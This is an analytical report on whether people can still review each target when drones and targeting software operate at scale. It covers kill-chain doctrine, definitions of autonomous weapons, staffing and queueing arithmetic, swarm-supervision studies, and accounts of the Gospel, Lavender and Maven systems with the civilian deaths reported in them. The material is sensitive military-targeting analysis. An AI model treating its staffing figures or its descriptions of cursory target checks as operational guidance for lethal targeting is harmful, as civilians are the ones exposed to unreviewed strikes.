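# Human review of targets and full autonomy when weapons are used in very large numbers

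## What counts as human review, and what counts as full autonomy?

Targeting is the process by which an armed force chooses what to attack and what to attack it with. Analysts, lawyers, commanders and weapon operators usually share the work. Some software now proposes targets to people, and some weapons choose targets themselves after someone launches them. Cheap drones have also made it possible to attack many more targets at once, and it is unclear whether people can still look at each one.

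In target review, a person checks before an attack that sensors or analysts have identified a proposed target correctly and that the force may lawfully attack it. Per-target review means doing this separately for every target.

Suppose a brigade's reconnaissance drone films a column of 100 vehicles on a road, and the brigade has a small attack drone ready for each one. It could approve the attack vehicle by vehicle, approve the column as a whole, or tell the drones to attack any military vehicle they find on that stretch of road during the next two hours. A person makes a decision in all three cases, but with very different knowledge of what the drones will attack.

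### One target, from detection to damage assessment

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to an attack the "kill chain". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before the May 2026 revision, divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

- **Find.** A sensor picks up something that might be a target. Commanders should have set out beforehand what they are looking for. A person may notice the vehicle on video, or software may flag it.
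- **Fix.** Staff point more sensors at the vehicle to establish what it is and exactly where it is. This is where someone has to tell an army truck from a civilian lorry.
- **Track.** Sensors keep the vehicle in view. If they lose it, staff may have to repeat the fix and perhaps the find as well. They also estimate how long the vehicle will stay open to attack, which sets the decision window: the time between finding a target and losing the chance to attack it.
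- **Target.** Staff check the proposed attack against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to civilians, pick a weapon and obtain approval. Because it contains so many checks, this can be the longest step.
- **Engage.** Someone confirms that the vehicle is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator. Unless the weapon can receive a later order to abort, this is the last point at which a person can stop the attack.
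- **Assess.** Sensors look at the result, and staff decide whether to attack again.

Target review falls mostly in the fix and target steps, with a final confirmation in the engage step. In practice, staff run steps in parallel to save time, and find and fix can happen almost together when the aircraft that detects a target also carries the weapon. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), places positive identification in the fix step of a chain nearly identical to the American one. The May 2026 revision of the American publication added requirements on limiting and responding to civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).

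The time available for the checks depends on whether the targeting is deliberate or dynamic. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to put in a plan. For the U.S. Air Force, the plan is the air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours of operations and usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Dynamic targeting covers targets identified too late to include in the plan, and staff may have only minutes to check them. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) makes the same distinction, and uses these terms instead of its older "planned" and "immediate" to match its allies. Both kinds of targeting can involve fixed or moving targets. An attack on the column could be deliberate if intelligence officers learned on Monday that it would cross a certain bridge on Friday, but would be dynamic if a drone came across it by chance.

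In deliberate targeting, intelligence agencies first test the evidence behind each target (vetting). Staff then check that the target still matters and that attacking it would comply with the law of war (validation). The targets go onto a ranked list, and the commander approves all or part of it. One signature can therefore cover a great many targets, but somebody has already examined each one. Much of the argument about scale depends on whether a force is only approving targets in bulk or also reviewing them in bulk.

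American doctrine holds that the steps for dynamic targets differ in timing but not in substance, and the list of checks is the same. But the same publication warns that compressing the decision adds risk, including possible harm to civilians, because staff have less time to coordinate or to match the weapon to the target.

### Weapons that choose targets, and software that proposes them

Many states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, define an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person activates it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon's sensors trigger a strike when their readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military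 vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance which vehicle the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

A weapon can meet that definition without using artificial intelligence or being a drone. Mines meet it, and so do some automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The Israeli Harpy, which could detect and attack enemy radars from the early 1990s, arguably met the Pentagon's similar definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*.

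The ICRC definition does not cover autonomy in other functions, such as navigating or locking on to a target that a person has already picked. It therefore usually excludes terminal guidance, which is software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. Outlook India (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry describes its newer interceptor drones as working this way. The operator selects the incoming aircraft and orders the attack, and the drone then flies to the aircraft and hits it by itself.

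A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets and leaves the attack decision to a person. The ICRC treats such systems separately from autonomous weapons. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, American commanders draw much the same line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues instead that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. The argument has some force, because an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen adds little to the software's choice. Still, the distinction is worth keeping. If a decision-support system leads to a wrongful strike, a person had the chance to refuse and did not take it, perhaps for lack of time or information. With an autonomous weapon, there may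 have been no such chance, so the remedy would have to be different.

People often classify these arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a person vetoes it. With a human out of the loop, no person approves or vetoes attacks. These labels are useful but imprecise. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". Read literally, this definition excludes nearly every real weapon, because someone has to switch it on. Outlook India notes that the labels are not universally agreed legal classifications. Official standards also vary. The United States, Britain and NATO each word the required human role differently, according to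 The Cove, an Australian Army website. Anews reports that a treaty conference in November 2026 ended without dedicated rules on autonomous weapons, leaving experts to continue talks in 2027 and 2028.

The same machine can also fall under different labels. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator *on* the loop, and according to Just Security, the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator *in* the loop. An inspector could not tell from the hardware alone which rule its users follow.

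Targeting is fully autonomous when no person chooses or approves the particular target and no person can intervene before the strike. Some uses of autonomous weapons do not meet this definition, such as an autonomous gun watched by a sailor who can stop it.

### Three ways to approve 100 drones

Suppose first that the brigade approves the vehicles one by one. Each drone sends back its camera picture, and a person checks the vehicle and approves or refuses the attack. The column needs 100 separate reviews. If vehicle 63 is an ambulance, the reviewer has a fair chance of noticing.

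Now suppose the commander watches the reconnaissance video, concludes that the column belongs to the enemy and approves all 100 attacks together. Software then assigns a vehicle to each drone. The commander's approval is a group authorisation, meaning one human decision that covers several targets, a class of targets, or everything of that class in a set area and time. Whether this counts as human selection depends on how closely the commander examined the column and on whether it is still the same column when the drones arrive.

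American policy leaves room for this kind of approval. The version of the Pentagon's autonomy directive that a June 2026 White House memorandum ordered it to update classifies weapons as semi-autonomous if they attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" selected by an operator. One of its examples of a target group is a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security tests the wording with a swarm that a brigade launches at such a formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance has spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition doesn't make clear whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. In the 100-drone case, once the column breaks up, the drones have to decide which vehicles were in it, and a truck that was never on the video may match the profile just as well.

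In the widest form of approval, the commander authorises attacks on anything that matches the profile of a military vehicle along ten kilometres of road for two hours, without identifying any particular vehicle. The drones are then autonomous weapons under the ICRC definition. The commander has to judge every strike that could happen on that road during those two hours, including strikes on vehicles that have not yet arrived, rather than judge individual vehicles. The ICRC also treats each target that an autonomous weapon selects as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. Others define an attack differently, but on the ICRC's view a single decision requires up to 100 legal judgements.

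That is only feasible if something limits what can go wrong. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) groups the possible limits under the weapon's settings, its surroundings and its supervision. The brigade could restrict which types of vehicle the drones may attack, and where and for how long they operate. It could also use them only on a road that civilians have left, and keep a supervisor with a working link and the power to call off an attack. These measures make bad outcomes less likely, but the drones would still attack individual vehicles that nobody has reviewed.

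A person can approve an area and leave the choice of target to software even when only one drone is used. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a *New York Times* investigation reported by Outlook India, operators directed the drone to the station, and its onboard software then appears to have chosen what to hit, probably propane tanks. The evidence comes from recovered wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed the account.

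The definitions sort the versions of the invented attack as follows.

| Approval | What the person judges | Position of the human | Autonomous weapon? | Fully autonomous targeting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | Each vehicle | In the loop | No | No |
| As a group, column intact | The column on video | In the loop for the column, not for each vehicle | Arguable | No |
| As a group, column scattered | The column as it was | Unclear | Probably, if the drones search for new targets | Depends on whether anyone can still stop them |
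| By area, with a supervisor | A type of vehicle, a road, two hours | On the loop | Yes | Not while the supervisor can stop each attack in time |
| By area, with no link | A type of vehicle, a road, two hours | Out of the loop | Yes | Yes |

### Stocks, mass attacks and swarms

A brigade might own 5,000 drones and launch 100 of them, with perhaps six closing on a vehicle at any one moment. For human review, the number of targets that need a decision within the same few minutes matters more than the total stock. That number can stay small even if a force uses up an enormous stock over a year.

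A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another, for example by dividing up targets or filling a gap when one of them is lost. If a hundred pilots each flew an FPV drone (a small first-person-view drone, steered by watching its camera picture) at the same column of vehicles, that would be a mass attack but not a swarm, and a human would choose every target.

Weapons can also coordinate without choosing their own targets. According to Just Security, Altius drones can coordinate as a group while an operator still decides on each target. In a minefield, by contrast, each mine selects its own victim without coordinating with the others. Swarming does make effects harder to predict. The ICRC warns that behaviour in complex swarms may arise from the interaction of their members, so that a commander can anticipate the effects only as probabilities. This matters most when a commander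 approves an area rather than individual targets, because the decision then rests entirely on what the commander anticipates.

### Three separate questions

Whether people can still review each target when there are very many depends on how fast targets arrive, how long a proper check takes, how many qualified people are available and how long the decision window stays open. A force that could review each target may not do so. For example, a brigade with plenty of reviewers may still approve targets by area rather than one by one, because it is quicker or because jamming has cut the video link.

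A large stock of weapons does not show that targeting has become fully autonomous, because autonomy depends on how forces use the weapons they own. Even if nobody could check 100 vehicles in five minutes, the brigade could send its drones ten at a time, or approve the column as a group while the vehicles stay together. If per-target review failed under pressure, full autonomy would be more tempting, but that would not prove that anyone had adopted it.

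An inspector verifying an arms-control agreement might use production figures as a production signal, meaning evidence of how many weapons a state makes, from which outsiders infer how it will use them. Even if every state with a million drones let them choose their own targets, the inspector would still have to count the drones and distinguish those with target-selecting software from identical airframes without it. Factory output might also give good warning of a coming offensive without showing who, if anyone, approves the targets.

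## How many targets can people review, and how many weapons can one person supervise?

A force that wants to review every target can run short of people or time. Adding reviewers can solve a shortage of people, but it won't help if a single review takes longer than the time available to decide.

### The staffing limit

The number of people who must be reviewing at any given moment is the number of targets arriving per hour multiplied by the hours that each review takes:

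reviewers on duty = targets per hour × hours per review

A force that strikes 13,000 targets in 30 days and reviews each one has to review about 433 a day, or 18 an hour. If each review takes one person ten minutes, the force needs three people working at all times, or nine reviewers on eight-hour shifts. If each review takes eight hours of work, it needs about 433 reviewers. The American campaign against Iran in 2026 was a little slower. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, lists more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. At that pace, the force would need about 7 reviewers for ten-minute reviews or 342 for eight-hour reviews.

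Ten minutes and eight hours are both assumptions. Ten minutes might be enough to compare new images of a known missile site with the existing file and the no-strike list. Eight hours might cover gathering evidence on an unfamiliar building, estimating the harm to civilians and taking legal advice. Armed forces do not appear to publish how long their reviews take. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) repeats reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes per target it would take about 770 shifts, and at eight hours it would take 37,000. Because the number of shifts varies by a factor of more than a thousand depending on the review time, a claim that people can or cannot review thousands of targets means little without a description of the review.

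The formula also gives a minimum. The nine reviewers in the example work every day for a month and review only targets that the force goes on to strike. Real reviewers also spend time on proposals they reject. If they rejected one proposal in five, 13,000 strikes would require 16,250 reviews.

UK Defence Journal describes a report in which a European general speaks of wanting to identify 3,000 targets per day. If each review took ten minutes, this would require about 63 reviewers working eight-hour days, which a large headquarters could probably find. If each review took eight hours, it would require 3,000.

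Headquarters have used staffs of roughly that size before. According to the research site Vision of Humanity, 2,000 personnel handled the targeting workload during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and 20 soldiers with AI tools managed an equivalent workload in an American exercise called Scarlet Dragon. The comparison covers targeting work as a whole, so it doesn't show that the 20 soldiers checked each target as closely as the 2,000 had. The exercise's organisers then set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds for the group as a whole. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have only 72 seconds per decision.

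A shortage of people can also cause problems before anyone has proposed a target. Joseph Votel, the general who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because "we didn't have the number of analysts". Software that analyzes this information would relieve the shortage, but it would also give reviewers more proposed targets to check.

### Spare reviewers for uneven arrivals

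Targets rarely arrive at a steady pace. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reports CENTCOM's count for the first two days in Iran. The running total reached about 6,000 in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and more than 11,000 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). The pace fell from roughly 625 targets a day at the start to about 220 a day in the last nine days. If each review takes ten minutes, the number of reviewers needed falls from 13 to 5.

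Staff can handle part of the opening surge by reviewing deliberate targets in the weeks before the first aircraft takes off, but they cannot do this for dynamic targets. General Dan Caine, chairman of the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, according to the news site LatestLY. Over 38 days, that averages between four and five an hour. At ten minutes each, a single reviewer on duty would be busy 73 percent of the time, so one looks like enough.

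One reviewer is not enough, because some targets will appear while the reviewer is still working on an earlier one. Queueing theory gives the expected delay. The table assumes that dynamic targets appear at random around the average rate and that reviews vary in length around an average of ten minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of targets that have to wait | Average wait before a review starts |
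|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27 minutes |
| 2 | 20% | 1.5 minutes |
| 3 | 4% | 11 seconds |

With three reviewers on duty, each is idle about three-quarters of the time. This slack is needed so that someone can review a target before it drives away. The table is probably optimistic, because real targets tend to appear in bunches, which makes the waits longer. This happens, for example, when an air-defence unit switches on all its radars or a convoy leaves cover.

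### The time limit

Now suppose that 1,000 decisions all fall due within the same minute, perhaps because 1,000 drones reach their targets together. If each decision takes ten seconds, one person can make six, so the force needs 167 people available at once. It needs 500 if each decision takes 30 seconds, and 1,000 if each takes a full minute. If each decision takes ten minutes, no number of people can meet the deadline.

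The brigade with 100 drones faces a milder version of this problem when it attacks a column of 100 vehicles. If the drones must strike within five minutes and a reviewer can check a vehicle on video in 30 seconds, ten reviewers can cover the column. If each check takes ten minutes, no reviewer can properly check even one vehicle in time.

The staffing formula counts hours of labour, but the window limits elapsed time. Eight specialists might finish eight hours of work in one hour if they can all work simultaneously. But some steps have to wait for others. For example, nobody can estimate the harm to civilians until someone has established where the target is and which weapon would hit it. A review therefore takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, however many specialists a headquarters has.

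Air forces have long aimed to strike targets within a few minutes. In 2000 General John Jumper, then head of the U.S. Air Combat Command, said he wanted to cut the time needed to destroy emerging targets to "single-digit minutes", and Vision of Humanity reports that forces have long since beaten that goal. A ten-minute review would not fit within Jumper's limit, and a five-minute review might not either, because the weapon also needs time to reach the target.

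A force that reaches this limit still has several ways to keep reviewing each target. It can examine the vehicles earlier, while they are still parked in a depot. It can keep a reconnaissance drone overhead so that the target stays in view and there is still time to review it. It can send its own drones in smaller groups, which loses the element of surprise but gives the reviewers time to catch up. It can also shorten the check, although a ten-second check that fits the time available may not catch many mistakes.

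### How many machines one person can handle

Someone also has to supervise the weapons while they fly. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can handle at an acceptable standard. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the usual formula, which applies to machines of the same kind:

fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone + time per interaction) ÷ time per interaction

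This is the same as dividing the time alone by the time per interaction and adding one. The pilot of an FPV drone has to steer constantly, so the time alone is zero and the fan-out is 1. If a drone can fly by itself for five minutes and then needs ten seconds of attention, the fan-out is 31, because the operator can give 30 other drones ten seconds each while the first flies alone.

Official practice has mostly kept the number of aircraft per person low. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, says that American civil rules forbid one person to fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. It adds that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave at least one operator per aircraft as the military baseline in 2019. These are rules and habits rather than technical limits. A DARPA program called CODE put several cooperating aircraft under one mission commander,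 and its trials included periods with communications offline. A commander cannot intervene without a link, so those periods showed what the aircraft could do alone, not how many a person can supervise.

Older laboratory measurements gave modest numbers. *Plan or not* (2014) had people direct a robot through a simulated search-and-rescue task, and measured a fan-out of 1.66 for a basic robot and 2.30 for one that could make its own plans. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises earlier work by Olsen and Wood, who found that the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight. They suspected that this plateau depended heavily on the task, and the 2014 paper's own experiments found no plateau in some tasks.

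Fan-out has the same weakness as the staffing formula, since it is an average and several machines can need help at the same time. If all 31 drones need attention at once, the last one waits five minutes. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn manual tasks with occasional human help, estimates from measurements on single robots that ten robots would take up between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of one operator's time, depending on the task. That would seem to leave the operator plenty of capacity, but the paper warns that these averages put no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Its robots can pause until help comes, which a drone approaching a moving vehicle generally cannot do.

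### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) program aimed for a far higher ratio of vehicles to people. Two contractor teams built swarms of small drones and ground robots and ran mock missions with them at American urban training sites. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one user on Northrop Grumman's team controlled 174 vehicles, according to Taranta and colleagues. The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, also measured the strain on its commanders. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) firmly concludes that one person can.

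The commander worked in a closed room, out of sight of the swarm, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the site as a model on a table. Team members had written a mission plan beforehand. The commander triggered it in stages and, for most of the mission, did not steer any vehicles. To respond to events, the commander picked from a menu of preset tactics, such as surveying a building, and software usually chose which vehicles would carry them out. The vehicles planned their own routes and swapped places when batteries ran low. Other people changed the batteries, kept watch for safety and ran the communications system.

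The number of physical robots was a little lower than the title suggests. In the main shifts with a single commander, between 14 and 17 November, the swarms had 81 to 93 physical vehicles, and simulated vehicles brought the totals above 100. On the day the team put 140 physical vehicles in the launch area, two commanders split the site.

To measure workload, the researchers fitted the commanders with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up speech. A meter recorded the noise in the room. Every five seconds, neural networks turned these readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, with overload starting at 60. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3 percent) were in the overload range.

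Some periods were much worse than the average. On 16 November, one commander spent 35 minutes trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while important visitors watched, and 16 percent of the scores from that period showed overload. The longest unbroken overload of the exercise came the next day, when the communications network kept failing, and lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. An overload of that length is tolerable when someone is moving robots around a training site, but it could be longer than the time available to decide whether to approve an attack.

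Even the 3 percent may be unreliable. The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. The headset had no eye tracker, so for visual workload, probably a large part of the job, the researchers used an average value from a model of a different task. The noise meter failed on every shift. The estimates could also be too high, because stress seems to have inflated the scores for physical effort. The commanders' own ratings of their workload were mostly lower than the estimates.

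The commanders' difficulties are perhaps more informative than the percentage. Both said that picking out individual vehicles raised their workload, and one called it "not only tedious, but error prone". When the software could not choose vehicles for them, they had no attention left for anything else. The system handled a hundred robots because its commander seldom had to think about them individually, whereas reviewing each target requires that kind of attention.

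The commanders did not review targets in the ordinary sense, because nobody had to decide whether a figure in a doorway was carrying a rifle or a shovel. DARPA had marked the site with AprilTags, printed patterns similar to QR codes, which stood for hostile fighters, non-combatants, explosive devices and so on. A robot's camera read a tag, software looked up its number in a table, and the matching icon appeared in the commander's headset. If the robot read the tag correctly, the identification was correct by design.

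Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with real, fallible recognition might add to the commander's workload, and they expect that even a few live video feeds would. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles kept dropping off the network. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that one trained person can direct the movement of about a hundred robots, but it provides almost no evidence of how many attacks that person could review.

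### What supervisors lose as the numbers grow

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in a city centre. The drones flew themselves, and the pilots stepped in when one lost its GPS signal or came close to a collision. Three times in each seven-minute mission, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions, such as how many drones had stopped and why. A score of 1 means every answer was right.

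| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, rated by the pilots from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The last row gives the points per drone multiplied by the size of the fleet, and it shows why commanders may be tempted to keep adding drones. Fifteen drones did more than twice the work of five, but the supervisor's knowledge of what individual drones were doing got much worse. An organisation that judged the arrangement only by its output would miss that decline.

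The pilots coped with 15 drones by mostly leaving them alone until an alarm sounded, whereas with five they intervened often and adjusted the plan. One pilot said that five would be comfortable in the real world and ten would be pushing it, while "15 I only do in a simulator". Xu and colleagues put the manageable range at 5 to 10 drones.

Six pilots is a very small sample, and their scores varied widely. Larger fleets also had more GPS failures, so the pilots had more to keep track of than the number of drones alone would suggest. Still, the change in behaviour matters for weapons, because waiting for alarms works if the machine can detect its own faults, as a drone can when it loses its GPS signal. If a drone misidentifies a civilian lorry as an army truck, it may detect no fault and raise no alarm.

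The number of machines can also change during a mission, as some crash and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones flying in a flock. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and they reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 16 people, the size of the flock changed by at most two drones between clips. In the second, with the other 18 people, it changed by up to 16 drones.

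People's workload depended on how many drones they had just been watching as well as on the current number. They tended to rate a clip as more demanding after a small decrease, and less demanding after a small increase, than when the flock had been that size all along. This pattern disappeared after large jumps in either direction, possibly because the surprise made people judge the workload afresh. Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but it fell after sudden increases of eight drones or more and rose after equally sudden decreases.

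The effects were modest, and spotting a missing dot is very different from supervising weapons. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most such monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with new problems. But if the result does apply to target review, a headquarters should not expect its reviewers to recover as soon as a surge of targets starts to ease. A sudden surge would also reduce their accuracy when they have the most targets to check.

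### Adding target review to the supervisor's job

None of these studies required the supervisor to judge whether an attack was lawful, but the fan-out formula gives a rough estimate of how many weapons one person could supervise with that duty. In the earlier example, a drone flies alone for five minutes before it needs attention. If it needs attention because it has found a possible target, and the operator spends ten seconds on that target, the fan-out is 31. With the 20 seconds reported from the Israeli campaign, it is 16. With a one-minute check it is 6, and with a ten-minute check it is 1.5, which means one person could supervise only one drone.

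The force could have one person supervise the flying and a separate group review the possible targets. Thirty-one drones that each find something about every five minutes produce 360 possible targets an hour. If each review takes ten minutes, the staffing formula gives 60 reviewers on duty, and each drone would have to keep its target in view for at least ten minutes while it waited for an answer.

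## What happened to review when software multiplied the targets?

Israel and the United States have fought recent wars with decision-support systems that propose targets in large numbers. Officials in both countries have described what the systems do and said that people approve the strikes. Almost everything known about how closely those people reviewed the targets comes from anonymous officers or from investigations after something went wrong.

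### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has publicly discussed the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that picks out buildings and facilities to bomb. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military said it was using AI to select many targets in real time, and that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. The Conversation repeats a former intelligence officer's description of the system as "a mass assassination factory". By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets since 7 October, or roughly 320 a day. That total includes targets that analysts found by other means, so it doesn't show how much the software added.

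Lavender marks people rather than buildings. The main account is Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to a summary in Fortune (2024), the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The data behind the scores included some civil defence workers, so the software could have given similar civilians high scores. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a potential target had gone home, often to a family.

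Abraham reports that before the army relied on the list, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent belonged to Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list. They had no duty to check why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence, according to the passage quoted in Longreads (2024). One officer said he typically spent 20 seconds on each target, making sure that the person was male.

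If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 people who did not belong to Hamas. Lowering the score needed to get onto the list would lengthen it and probably raise the share of mistakes, so a sample taken early in the war might not represent the list a month later. The 20-second check would catch few of these errors. It would stop an attack on a woman the software had marked, but not on a male civil defence worker.

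The Israeli military disputes this account. It has said that Lavender is "simply a database", according to *The Conversation*, and it told the *Guardian* in 2024 that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. This does not fully answer the officers' allegation, which was about what they did in practice.

The officers are unnamed, and Fortune could not verify their account. But Dawn notes that all six had served during the Gaza offensive and had used these systems themselves. Abraham has said in GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that some of his sources are whistleblowers, while others talk openly because they think everything the army did in the war was justified. The second group would have little reason to make the checks sound worse than they were. Still, without the military's logs, outsiders can't tell whether 20-second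 checks were typical of the whole effort or only of a few desks in the first weeks.

A shortage of staff does not convincingly explain such short checks, because 26 people working eight-hour days could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished the list in a month. The officers told Abraham that they spent only seconds because the list was so long and most of the people on it mattered so little. If that is right, the army had decided that low-ranking suspects did not justify more of an analyst's time.

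### How Maven turns a detection into a proposed strike

The American system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program to apply computer vision to drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, dates Maven's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017, drawing on a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests over its role, and the data company Palantir took over.

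Algorithms trained on large amounts of drone footage first mark objects such as vehicles in new images. The software then combines these detections with radar, satellite and text reports to follow an object over time and compare its movements with a usual pattern. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts the results on one screen. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites senior American officials who said that Maven also identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons in the Iran campaign. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the U.S. Air Force, adds that Anthropic's language model Claude supplied "an additional reasoning layer".

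Maven does much of the find, fix and track steps of the kill chain and drafts part of the target step. People still have to judge whether the attack would be lawful and approve it. But the reviewer starts from a finished proposal, with a location, a priority and perhaps a weapon already attached, and may never see the detections the software discarded or the reports that didn't fit.

One claim is that 20 soldiers with AI tools matched the work of 2,000. In a 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson, a targeting operator said he could also approve targets faster with Maven, signing off on as many as 80 an hour compared with 30 without it. That works out at 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

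Both figures come from the people using the system, and no one has tested them independently. If they are even roughly right, the time spent on approval shrank far less than the time spent on everything else. The workforce fell by a factor of 100, while the rate of approval rose by a factor of 2.7. Most of the saving must have come from finding targets and assembling the evidence, which used to give a proposal several readers before it reached the person who signed. With 20 people instead of 2,000, far fewer people see a target before it is approved.

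Some of the gains that commanders report have nothing to do with approving strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI had cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, for example, credited AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds rather than 20 or 30 minutes. Warning a pilot faster takes no time away from target review, so Cooper's remark alone is poor evidence that anyone hurried the checks.

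Early versions of the software made many mistakes, so a human check mattered from the start. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Manson's book, which reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. These figures do not describe the later system that the United States used in Iran.

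In one known case, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked, which led to a disputed attack. This happened during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, when most American surveillance was trained on his compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. The vehicle was nearby, and the ground commander called in the attack. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

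Nothing in Shabibi's account suggests that the commander approved the attack without thinking, but Shabibi doesn't say what the commander knew about the vehicle beyond its presence on the road. Maven had detected the vehicle, and someone still had to find out who was in it.

Officials have rarely linked Maven to particular strikes. Airwars describes the first public case, in February 2024, when CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped to identify targets in Iraq. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. Up to three civilians died, according to local reports. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

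### How many targets the United States struck in Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. The table below combines official totals for the number of targets over the following weeks from several sources. Defense One (2026) took the first day's figure from military fact sheets, and the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* gives a figure for the first 100 hours. Rudaw and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) reported CENTCOM's totals for 24 March and 1 April. The other rows come from CENTCOM's fact sheets, and the last column is calculated from the running totals.

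| Period since the start | Targets struck, running total | Approximate targets per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 315 |
| 13 days (12 March) | About 6,000 | 450 |
| 25 days (24 March) | More than 9,000 | 250 |
| 29 days (28 March) | More than 11,000 | 500 |
| 33 days (1 April) | More than 12,300 | 325 |
| 38 days (6 April) | More than 13,000 | 140 |

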